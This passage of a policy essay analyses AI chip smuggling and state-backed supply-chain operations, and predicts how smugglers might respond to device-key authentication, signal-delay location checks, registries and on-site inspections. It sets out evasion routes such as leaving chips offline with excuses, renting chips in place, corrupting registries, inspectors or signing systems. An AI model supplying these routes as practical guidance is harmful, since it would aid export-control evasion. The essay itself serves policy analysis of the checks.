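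AI chips are worth so much more that the same improvement is easy to justify. If 10,000 chips were worth, hypothetically, $30,000 each, raising the chance of acceptance from 30% to 80% would be worth $150 million. The real price can be higher. A Chinese university paid $123,000 for two Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026, according to the Reuters article *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). At that price per chip, the gain would be about $307 million.

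These figures apply if the smuggler loses the chips when they fail inspection. If it loses only the sale, each rejected chip costs it only the profit. At a hypothetical profit of $5,000 a chip, the gain falls to $25 million, which is still 50 times the $500,000 cost of the equipment.

### What a rich smuggler can buy without a government

A private smuggler who expects to gain $150 million could sensibly spend tens of millions on evasion, enough to pay for engineers, packaging equipment and bribes. The smuggler might not need the bribes if an executive at the supplier wanted the sales, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Costly or skillful evasion therefore isn't enough to show that a government was involved.

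State backing increases the budget for evasion and also changes which investments are worthwhile, partly because a state can wait longer for results. Suppose a private investor wants a return of 20% a year. $1 million spent today would have to bring in about $6.2 million after ten years. An intelligence agency can spend the same money and wait ten years without having to show a return.

State backing can also reduce the risk of punishment. A private broker has to weigh the profit against the risk of prison. Stephanie McCloskey of VisionTech, for example, got 38 months. But a government can decline to arrest or extradite its own agents. It also has official powers, such as diverting a parcel, that a private smuggler could get only by corrupting an official.

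A state may also want something that has no sale price, such as access to another country's telephone network, so it may be willing to spend more than the goods are worth. Three documented operations show some of these differences, although none was an attempt to pass off an AI chip.

### Genuine equipment, intercepted on the way

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tampered with genuine equipment in transit. According to *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter article that later leaked, the agency intercepted shipments of routers, servers and other network devices bound for its targets. Staff took the devices to a secret location, installed implants that would later contact the agency, then repackaged the devices and sent them on.

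One shipment was for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which planned to use the devices in its internet backbone. An implant contacted the agency several months later. The agency then found that a mobile phone network used the same backbone, and it was able to collect records of who called whom and where they were.

Diverting the shipments took the help of other intelligence agencies, so a broker could not easily have done it. A broker would also have had little use for the call records. The usual defenses against counterfeits would not have helped the customer. The equipment came from its real manufacturer, so a certificate of conformance would have been true when signed, and the manufacturer could honestly have confirmed a serial number if the customer had asked.

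It is less clear how well the implants would have survived an inspection. The article doesn't mention whether the Syrian company opened the devices or tested them. Its author led the unit that did this work and was describing the unit's successes to colleagues, so the article is no guide to how often such operations failed.

One of the newsletter's photographs showed a box from the network equipment maker Cisco, whose chief executive complained to President Obama. Cisco responded by shipping equipment to fake addresses (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). A fake address makes a target's order harder to pick out, but it doesn't help a customer whose equipment has already been intercepted.

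Stewart, a Cisco executive quoted in a news story carried by MacSurfer, thought the risk of tampering was low for most customers. He added that a dedicated team is more likely to succeed at least once if it keeps trying for a very long time. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a rate that would put a broker out of business. If failures don't alert the target, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success, and 50 give about 92%.

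### A product made for one customer

Israel's intelligence agency, Mossad, manufactured explosive pagers that Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed armed group, bought. On September 17, 2024, thousands of them exploded in Lebanon, most in areas Hezbollah controlled, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*, a Reuters investigation published in The Times of Israel, reports that the two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400. Israel had neither confirmed nor denied a role when Reuters published the investigation, but two retired Mossad agents later described the operation in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*.

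Mossad had learned that Hezbollah bought pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. The former agents said that Mossad set up shell companies, including one in Hungary, obtained a license to use the brand, and made a larger pager with explosives inside. Fortune (2024) reported that, after the attack, Gold Apollo said it had let BAC Consulting, a Budapest company, use its brand for several years and that BAC had made the model, the AR-924.

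If Hezbollah had followed the standard advice and asked the company whose name was on the product, Gold Apollo could truthfully have confirmed the license. Its chairman had put the AR-924 on the company's website, though he told reporters he knew nothing about the plot.

A new pager model with an unfamiliar battery also needed a history that buyers could find online. Reuters found web pages for the pager, two online shops that listed the battery, and forum posts that praised the battery although nobody could buy it. One website gave the address of a Hong Kong company that didn't appear in the city's corporate records. A former Israeli intelligence officer who had not worked on the operation told Reuters that buyers become suspicious when they search for a product and find nothing.

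Private smugglers invent histories too, as one defendant allegedly did in the failed Thai server order, but they would have found it much harder to copy Mossad's prices. According to the former agents, a saleswoman who didn't know whom she was working for offered Hezbollah the first batch free. When other people wanted to buy the pager, the agents quoted a high price to put them off. A person familiar with Hezbollah's investigation told Reuters instead that the seller kept cutting the price until the group's buyer agreed. On either account, the seller wasn't trying to make money, so a broker seeking a profit would have rejected the whole project.

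The walkie-talkies took even more patience. Mossad began work on them more than ten years before the attack, and Hezbollah bought over 16,000. They lay dormant for a decade, longer than most private investors would wait for a return.

Hezbollah inspected the pagers when they arrived in February 2024, putting them through airport security scanners to see whether they set off an alarm, and they didn't. Comparing a pager with an exemplar would not have helped, because no harmless AR-924 existed. Comparing the pagers with one another, a method that exposes many mixed lots of counterfeit chips, would probably have shown no differences.

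Ordinary measurement could still have detected the alteration. Two battery experts told Reuters that the battery packs held far less power than expected for their weight. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries drained quickly but apparently didn't treat it as a security problem. Even a state that controls the whole factory has to hide its changes inside a physical object, and a buyer who measures how that object performs may notice them.

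### Russia's licensed buyers

Russia's alleged purchasing network relied on much more ordinary methods. In December 2022, US prosecutors announced charges against seven people connected to two Moscow companies, Serniya Engineering and Sertal. According to the US Department of Justice's *Five Russian Nationals, Including Suspected FSB Officer, and Two U.S. Nationals Charged*, the companies worked under the direction of Russian intelligence services to obtain electronics and test equipment for Russia's defense industry. No court had ruled on these allegations when prosecutors announced them.

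The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Yevgeniy Grinin et al* (2022) contains unusually specific evidence of a link to the state. Sertal held a license from the FSB, Russia's main security agency, to work with state secrets up to top secret. In August 2020 it mentioned the renewed license in a letter offering its services to an institute that developed nuclear weapons. The network's customers allegedly included the defense ministry, the foreign intelligence service and parts of the FSB.

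The FSB may also have supplied a courier. In October 2022, Estonian border officers stopped Vadim Konoshchenok, who described himself as an FSB colonel, and found 35 types of semiconductors and other electronic components. They stopped him again the next month with thousands of bullets.

In other respects, the network allegedly worked as private smugglers do, using shell companies, an alias, false statements about the end user and understated values on shipping papers. Workers repackaged goods and sent them through places such as Estonia, Finland, Germany and Hong Kong. The U.S. Department of Justice describes similar methods in the case of Marchenko, a money launderer who sent small electronic displays to Russia through companies in Hong Kong. Between May 2022 and August 2023, his shell companies moved more than $1.6 million to the United States to buy the displays. Anyone can register a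 shell company, so finding one doesn't show that a state is involved.

State backing probably helped the network survive more than it improved its methods, because a supplier with government customers has a good reason to start again under another name. The United States put Serniya and Sertal on its export blacklist and sanctioned them in March 2022, which could have put a small broker out of business. But the Financial Times later found that a Russian company under the same control as one part of the network was still buying European technology, according to Obshchaya Gazeta's copy of the story, *Russian spy network smuggles sensitive EU tech despite sanctions*.

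Legal protection had limits, since Estonia arrested Konoshchenok, one of the five Russians charged, and later extradited him to the United States. The other four were still at large when prosecutors announced the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Being a fugitive doesn't prove state protection. Steven Chang, a defendant in the Super Micro case, is also a fugitive, and prosecutors have not accused any government of sheltering him.

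The Russian network bought real products from manufacturers and lied about who wanted them. Prosecutors do not allege that it altered a chip to get it past an authentication test. The NSA started with genuine equipment and Mossad made its own, so they too avoided the work that takes most of a component counterfeiter's effort, making an old or inferior part look like a better one. These operations suggest that a state will often look for a point in the supply chain where it doesn't have to imitate anything. But they became public through a leak, an attack and arrests, so they may not be typical.

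### Toleration and direction

A government can help counterfeiters just by leaving them alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee found that China had done this, and one of the committee's witnesses described factories of 10,000 to 15,000 people set up for counterfeiting.

At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2011), Senator Mark Udall asked whether there was "evidence of complicity" by the government, or whether it had only ignored the counterfeiting. Richard Hillman of GAO replied that the agency's investigation had found nothing on that subject. When another senator asked about sabotage, Hillman thought motives other than money were possible, but said the vendors his investigators had dealt with looked more like a "boiler room", a high-pressure sales operation. GAO had set out to buy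 parts and test them, so its failure to find official involvement is weak evidence that there was none.

Brian Toohey, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, gave better evidence that the Chinese government tolerated chip counterfeiting. He said that a special Chinese campaign against counterfeiting earlier in 2011 had produced real results in industries such as pharmaceuticals, but had not included semiconductors. If he was right, the government could have acted against chip counterfeiters but had other priorities. Toohey also told the senators that his association had worked with Chinese officials to set up a legitimate chip market in Shenzhen, which doesn't fit well with a policy of promoting counterfeits.

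The Chinese government did obstruct the inquiry. It refused to let the committee's staff into mainland China, and an embassy official warned them that unfavorable results could damage relations between the two countries. Officials may have been protecting the counterfeiters or avoiding embarrassment, but neither motive would mean that they directed the counterfeiting.

A state that tolerates counterfeiting affects the broker's decision by reducing the risk of punishment and letting workshops grow, share suppliers and sell in public markets. But the counterfeiter still has to make a profit, and has no new reason to spend $500,000 on a better coating if customers will accept the old one. A state that directed the counterfeiting would provide orders, money, staff or secret information, all of which can leave evidence. In the Russian case, the FSB license and the list of government customers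 are evidence of this kind. The Senate committee reported nothing similar for China's counterfeiters.

The evidence about AI chips is more disputed. US authorities suspect that a former executive of the Singapore data-center company Megaspeed is a Chinese spy, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). China calls the accusation "groundless". Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* describes US intelligence indicating that China's security ministry had recruited her to target Nvidia's chief executive. But the US attorney general said on November 12, 2026, that the Justice Department had not yet decided whether she was a spy, and officials reportedly disagreed about the strength of the evidence.

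The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its export blacklist on November 23, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a criminal investigation is under way, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The listing is not a finding that Megaspeed worked for an intelligence service.

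If proved, the allegation would be an example of a state cultivating someone with access to the head of a chip company, but it would not show that any inspection had failed as a result. According to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, Nvidia told the New York Times in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of chips going to China. Nvidia was the seller, so an independent inspection would be more convincing.

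### The cheaper routes open to a state

A government that wants computing power may be able to buy or rent it without deceiving an inspector. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on the US export blacklist since 2001, paid $123,000 for two H200 chips. It bought them from a Chinese supplier and published the purchase on its website. It also rented Nvidia chips from Chinese companies under five contracts. Two of these, awarded in January 2026, each covered seven months' use of servers with eight H200s, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's China Problem Deepens as Blacklisted, PLA-Linked University Acquires H200 Chips*.

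Chinese military units have sought Nvidia products in much the same way. The business-intelligence company WireScreen examined about 3,800 procurement records and found some 500 such cases between 2019 and 2025. Buying and using the chips was not illegal in China at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. A unit that publicly requests a restricted chip can probably guess that it will be smuggled, but the request is not an order to smuggle it.

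The amounts were usually small. Thubron notes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that many records concerned a single eight-chip server or rented computing. Separately, The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 companies listed as Nvidia partners had won contracts to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers since 2022. The contracts averaged about $250,000. Some may not have involved Nvidia products, and the records don't confirm delivery. Public records also omit the military's secret purchases, and large secret purchases are the most likely to justify elaborate evasion.

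For larger needs, a state can rent computing abroad. Investigators suspected that Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia served customers in China remotely. Znews reported that this was not necessarily illegal. At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 chips for a year would cost about $175 million. Buying them at the earlier invented price of $30,000 each would cost $300 million, plus electricity and the cost of evasion. A state that needed the chips for only a year would do better to rent them, if it didn't mind the data center's owner knowing about the work.

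China can also make its own chips. Thubron reports that Beijing has steered companies away from Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits, and toward local alternatives. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has "millions of domestic chips", enough for every military use. Nvidia wants looser export rules, so it has an interest in arguing that the controls don't deprive China's military of anything. The universities' purchases suggest that some users still prefer Nvidia's chips.

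These alternatives have the same effect as the broker's less careful buyer. A state gains from defeating an inspection only to the extent that it gets something better than it could rent, make or buy openly. Policy can change that gain. Washington began to allow some H200 exports to China in January 2026, which gave ordinary Chinese companies less reason to smuggle that model, although blacklisted institutions still could not get it legally. But if the US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad succeeds in closing foreign data centers to Chinese companies, smuggled chips will become more valuable to them, and a state that wants the same computing power will have more reason to pay for better evasion.

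## What does this history predict for AI chip authentication?

Component counterfeiters seem to have focused on altering the features buyers checked, as long as the changes were cheap. If smugglers of AI chips behave the same way, their response to a new check will depend on what the check can establish. For example, a genuine chip smuggled into the wrong country can pass an authenticity test without being altered.

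### Genuineness, identity and custody

A chip is genuine if the company named on it made it and its model and grade match its markings. Its identity is which individual chip it is among the thousands or millions of the same model. Its custody is where it is and who controls it. Authentication covers genuineness and identity, but custody needs separate evidence.

Component inspectors seldom identify individual chips, because most chips carry only a lot code. Individual identification matters more for AI chips, because an official can't show that a particular chip has left a country without telling it apart from those that stayed.

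Confirming a chip's location does not identify who is using it. A chip may be in Malaysia, the location listed in its export papers, while a company in China rents it over the internet.

### How a device key answers a challenge

A signed certificate can't show that the parts in a box are the ones it describes. A device key can, because the secret that produces the signature is inside the part. The method begins at the factory:

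1. The maker gives each chip a pair of mathematically linked keys, or has the chip generate them. The secret key stays in the chip.
2. The maker puts the matching public key in a certificate with the chip's model and serial number, and signs the certificate.
3. The maker enters the serial number and public key in a registry, and later adds the customer's name.
4. To check the chip, an inspector's computer sends it a random number that nobody has used before.
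5. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature with its certificate.
6. The inspector's computer verifies the maker's signature on the certificate, then uses the chip's public key to verify the signature on the random number.
7. The inspector looks up the serial number in the registry to see who should have the chip.

A recording of an earlier answer is useless because the number is different each time. A dummy server can't answer because it has no secret key. A genuine chip borrowed from another customer can answer, but its certificate gives its serial number, so the inspector will notice the swap by comparing the serial number with the delivery list.

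Computer makers already use this method for a small security chip on the circuit board. The chip's manufacturer creates a key on it and installs a signed certificate, according to the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Other companies can then add certificates that tie the key to the board and to the finished system, as Embedded Computing Design's *Add Trust to Your Supply Chain* explains. But a key in a separate security chip doesn't identify an AI processor, which someone might move to another board, so the processor needs its own key.

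Recent AI processors have a key in the die. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, from 2025, reports a successful demonstration of location checks using the H100's ability to prove its identity. The key survives relabeling, and it would also survive die recovery because it moves into the new package with the silicon.

### How signal delay limits distance

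An answer that arrives over the internet shows only that the genuine chip is connected somewhere. A location check therefore also measures how long the answer takes to reach a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and they have to go out and back, so:

distance ≤ speed × delay ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's signed answer 4 milliseconds after sending a challenge. If signals travel at 200 kilometers per millisecond, the chip can be at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometers away. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, which gives a limit of 600 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so an answer from there would take about 17 milliseconds even at that speed.

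The chip's holder can delay an answer but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer proves little, because congestion or an indirect route could also cause the delay.

The method works best between places that are far apart. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a chip that answers a landmark there in two milliseconds could still be in China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separated the narrower task of showing that a chip is outside a restricted country from confirming its exact location. It recommended adding the narrower check to chips as soon as possible.

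In another approach, described by a speaker in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, neighboring systems keep confirming one another's presence, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. These checks don't reveal where the group is.

The table compares the checks, assuming that each works as intended.

| Situation | Reading labels | Device key | Device key and signal delay | Checking who uses the chip |
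|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy server in the declared warehouse | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Genuine chip moved to a distant country, with its label on a dummy | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Genuine chip in the declared data center, rented to a forbidden customer | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The chip in the second row passes the key challenge because it is genuine. The dummy fails if an inspector in the warehouse connects directly to the server there. But if the inspector accepts an answer over the internet without timing it, the genuine chip can answer correctly from another country.

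### Nvidia's tool

In 2025 Nvidia still claimed publicly that it could not track its chips after selling them, according to Bangkok Post's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. That December it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their servers. The software sends information about the chips and servers to a cloud platform that Nvidia runs, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. It is not a built-in GPS tracker and can't switch a chip off remotely.

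PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* says that Nvidia's tool estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer the tool first for its Blackwell chips, which have better features for proving a chip's identity than earlier generations, and was looking at options for older chips.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia said the software verifies each chip's location and authenticity and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). For comparison, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. That would buy about 153,000 chips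 at a hypothetical $30,000 each.

Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to confirm that the chips are still where they should be, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. But it has not said what will happen to customers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

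### The Chip Security Act and other proposals

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On December 3 the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the text had changed little. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

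An earlier version shows how much choice the law might leave. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed that the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips within a year. This could be a location check by signal delay, a periodic on-site audit, or a statement from a reliable company that it still has all its chips. The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The text does not direct the department to require a remote off switch or physical changes to the hardware.

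The amendment would also require the department to estimate the cost of defeating the checks on a large scale. That estimate would supply C in the formula for when better evasion is profitable.

In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

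The most recent independent assessment, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also favors signal delay, which it found more cost-effective than physical inspection. According to CSET's summary in *export controls*, the best system would probably combine signal delay with a small number of visits.

Older proposals addressed harder cases, such as countries verifying each other's compliance with AI agreements. Heim (2025), a researcher at the think tank RAND, and his co-authors proposed six largely independent ways to do this, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, so that one failure would not defeat the whole system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, while others would require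 major investment.

### Labels and certificates

Both brokers and state-backed actors will probably keep faking labels for as long as inspectors rely on them, because labels are cheap to change. Component counterfeiters printed false date codes, and smugglers allegedly moved serial-number stickers with a hair dryer. A state would have little reason to spend more on a more elaborate fake, but someone inside the manufacturer could help it match the serial numbers to the delivery list.

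Once inspectors start challenging device keys, false labels will be less useful in a warehouse. They will still help in transit, because customs officers rarely switch on the servers they examine, so I expect invented brands like SANDKYAN to outlast stickers on dummy servers.

If false labels became rare in seized goods and failed audits while inspectors still relied on reading them, this prediction would be wrong.

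Certificate fraud is likely to change more. Digital signatures make certificates harder to forge, so a broker would do better to obtain a valid signature on a false statement. VisionTech issued its own certificates, so it didn't need to forge anyone else's. A chip broker can likewise set up a company that signs a false end-user statement in its own name.

A state can afford a more convincing front company, with real premises and some honest business. The company may also obtain a license from a known brand, as Mossad's did from Gold Apollo. This prediction, too, will have failed if most certificate frauds found after digital signatures become standard involve forged signatures or stolen signing keys.

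### Registries

A registry entry is accurate when the maker creates it, but it can become false when somebody moves the chip. A broker therefore doesn't need to alter the registry. It can get an acceptable company entered as the customer, as Flying Tiger allegedly did when it joined Super Micro's approved list in Taiwan, and then not report that the chips have left.

Scrap is another likely weak point. Counterfeiters of electronic components got most of their raw material from discarded boards, and officials are unlikely to look for a chip that its owner has recorded as broken. Huizenga's amendment would partly address this by requiring a US company that vouches for its own chips to keep control of their repair and disposal. A foreign customer under a different kind of check might not have the same duty.

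A state-backed actor has more reason to target the registry itself. One false entry can mislead every inspector who later consults it, and an employee who maintains the records could make such entries for years. A private smuggler could bribe the same employee, but a state can also recruit someone long before it needs false entries.

An auditor could test these predictions by choosing chips at random from those recorded as scrapped, returned or transferred and asking to see them. If nearly all were accounted for while large-scale smuggling continued, smugglers would have to be using another route.

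### Device keys

The closest precedent is Intel's multiplier lock. After its introduction, rebadging became rare, and those who continued seem to have found samples without the lock.

Brokers will probably treat device keys the same way. A smuggler who moves a genuine chip already has the right key, so copying it helps only if an inspector will challenge the dummy left behind. Brokers are more likely to look for samples, older models and chips whose buyers don't have to enroll in a tracking system. Alan Hao Hsu bought H100s and H200s, which belong to the generation before Blackwell. If such chips start to sell at a premium on the black market relative to their computing power, that would be early evidence for the prediction.

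Coverage also has large gaps. Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, but C4ADS found that universities have also acquired restricted chips. Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to impose checks on chips inside the United States, where Hsu bought his.

A state would have the resources to attack a processor's key. Published research suggests that someone with physical access to a processor might extract its key, which is why Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying processors by their hardware characteristics instead. But a copied key gives a state only one false identity, while the secret that the manufacturer uses to sign certificates would let it create valid-looking identities for any number of devices. A state that needs many false identities is therefore more likely to target the manufacturer's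 signing system than individual chips.

A registry that recorded every check would help expose copied keys. If the same chip identity were checked in Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen within the same second, that would be strong evidence of copying. If such duplicates became common in goods from ordinary brokers, it would mean I had underestimated what brokers can do. A lack of duplicates would be weaker evidence that keys were not being copied, since someone with a copied key could keep the original chip offline.

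### Location checks

A location check works only if the chip is switched on and connected. A server can't respond if it is in a box, broken, or waiting for space in a data center. Company-1's allegedly false leases may have been meant to suggest that servers were waiting for space.

I therefore expect brokers to offer explanations for chips that stop responding more often than they try to falsify a signal's travel time. Suppose 2% of 100,000 tracked chips are offline on an ordinary day. That is 2,000 chips, worth $60 million at the hypothetical price of $30,000 each. If a smuggler removed another 200, the share offline would rise to 2.2%, and officials might not notice.

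The check is still useful because officials can investigate chips that don't respond. Honest owners also have a reason to keep their chips responding. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that reliable location reports would let owners show they had not diverted their chips, which could make compliance easier.

Brokers can also leave the chips where they are and rent them out. The chips would still pass every location check, so the Chip Security Act would do little to stop these rentals. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority over them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

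Unlike a broker, a government can also make the check illegal. Huizenga's amendment would have the Commerce Department allow flexibility in countries whose data laws conflict with the rules. A government that wanted to weaken the checks on its territory could pass a conflicting data law and give privacy as the reason. The concern might be sincere, because governments have good reasons to be wary of foreign software that reports on their data centers. In 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chips.

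An inspector could test the prediction about silence by visiting a random sample of chips that don't respond and a random sample of chips that do. If chips in both samples were present equally often, smugglers would not be using silence to hide missing chips.

### On-site inspection

An inspector can learn more from a visit than from a remote check if they do more than count servers. The inspector could choose servers on arrival, connect a computer to each one and challenge its keys. Dummies like those described in the Super Micro indictment would fail this test. The inspector could also ask for records of who had been using the chips.

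Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Even an accurate count would not reveal whether customers in China were using them.

Brokers will probably respond by trying to control the inspection, as Hong Dark did by choosing its own sample and the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with a friendly auditor. Remote inspections would make this easier. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a video inspection is easier to stage than a physical one, and that someone could use AI to fake the video feed.

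A state can refuse to admit the inspector, as China refused the Senate committee's staff. It can also delay the inspector's visa until the chips are back in place, or recruit the inspector. These responses are much easier than building a convincing fake server. But a refusal is visible, and a sensible licensing rule would treat it as a failed inspection.

Officials could compare how often they find missing chips on announced and surprise visits. If the rates were the same, holders would not be adapting to inspections in the way I expect.

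There may be too few inspectors to make that comparison. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would create work for ten more full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Their listed tasks include finalizing regulations, processing license applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but not visiting data centers.

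If exporters can satisfy the final law with an audit like the one Super Micro carried out in August 2025, smugglers can keep using dummies. They will have to change their methods only if the audit includes a key challenge or the Commerce Department also requires a location check.

### Does the pressure move to people?

Each of these predictions is that smugglers will target records, insiders or inspectors rather than alter the chips. Another bribed auditor would not be enough to confirm them, because prosecutors' accounts of the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases already involve insiders, at a time when chips were easy to fake and no law required strong checks on them.

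Showing a shift would require comparing cases from before and after inspectors began challenging keys. If smugglers respond to keys by corrupting people, false labels and dummies should become a smaller share of cases, and corrupt employees and false records a larger one. A rise in the number of bribery cases alone could just mean that investigators were looking harder.

To put pressure on people, a broker can offer money or a share of the sales. A state can also use threats, appeals to loyalty, or a relationship built over years. Nvidia's board says an independent investigation is continuing into reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Those reports are unproven and do not show that anyone altered a record or an inspection.

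The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers who report smuggling 10 to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee whose information led to a $50 million fine would receive $5 million to $15 million, which is probably more than most brokers would offer them to stay silent.

But the reward depends on someone paying the fine. Shell companies can disappear after a shipment, and a state can shelter the people behind them. The scheme should therefore work best when the employer is a large company with assets in the United States. It offers less to a clerk at a state-backed front abroad, who would also face much greater risk.

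### Is a chip with a secret key really like a sanded one?

The strongest reason to doubt these comparisons is that a cryptographic signature is either valid or invalid, so counterfeiters can't improve a forgery gradually. With coatings, they could make slight improvements each year while selling to buyers who didn't look closely. Blacktop probably benefited from this process, but a workshop that knows nothing about cryptography can't get closer to a valid signature by noticing which lots customers return.

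I think this objection is right about brokers and device keys, so the predictions rely more on cases where counterfeiters avoided a test than on cases where they improved a part's surface. The objection matters little for a false end-user statement or a compromised inspector, because in those cases there is no signature to break.

AI chips are probably also harder to counterfeit, which Akhoundov attributes to their complexity and to regulation. A workshop that sands scrap memory chips can't make a working H100, but this difficulty doesn't affect smugglers who deliver real chips.

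AI chips are easier to authenticate because few companies make them. Nvidia knows every data-center chip it has made and can create a registry without asking hundreds of brokers for their records. It can also add features to chips after selling them, which the maker of a discontinued amplifier could not do for parts already in circulation. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would need only a firmware update to let existing chips communicate with landmark servers.

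The same concentration makes a few employees and systems more valuable to an attacker. Software helps less if the chip's holder can decline to install it. Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip, and the Chip Security Act would not direct the Commerce Department to require that ability. A smuggled chip that never contacts a landmark can therefore still run AI models.

To close this gap, Representative Foster plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a license before connecting, according to Infobae. The law would probably change what smugglers attack. Under a tracking rule, they can use a chip without letting it report its location. If the chip won't work without a license, they have to defeat the license check or give up the chip, so attacks on the silicon and its software would become much more worthwhile. The history of components suggests that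 such attacks would be more common after a licensing law than they are now.

The main difference from component inspection is that the holder of an AI chip may be the party under inspection, which favors the smuggler. A component buyer owns the suspect part, wants to know whether it is genuine, and can send it to any laboratory. The holder of an AI chip can keep it for years, study it in private, and decide when to connect it. The inspector sees the chip for a few hours at most, or exchanges a few messages with it over the internet.

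Some supporters of chip security features accept this limit. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) proposes easing export rules for chips with such features, but excludes adversarial countries such as China and Russia because holders there might bypass the features. This exclusion is sensible, though it depends on custody checks in other countries, because a chip smuggled into an excluded country gives its holder the same physical access as a chip sold there.
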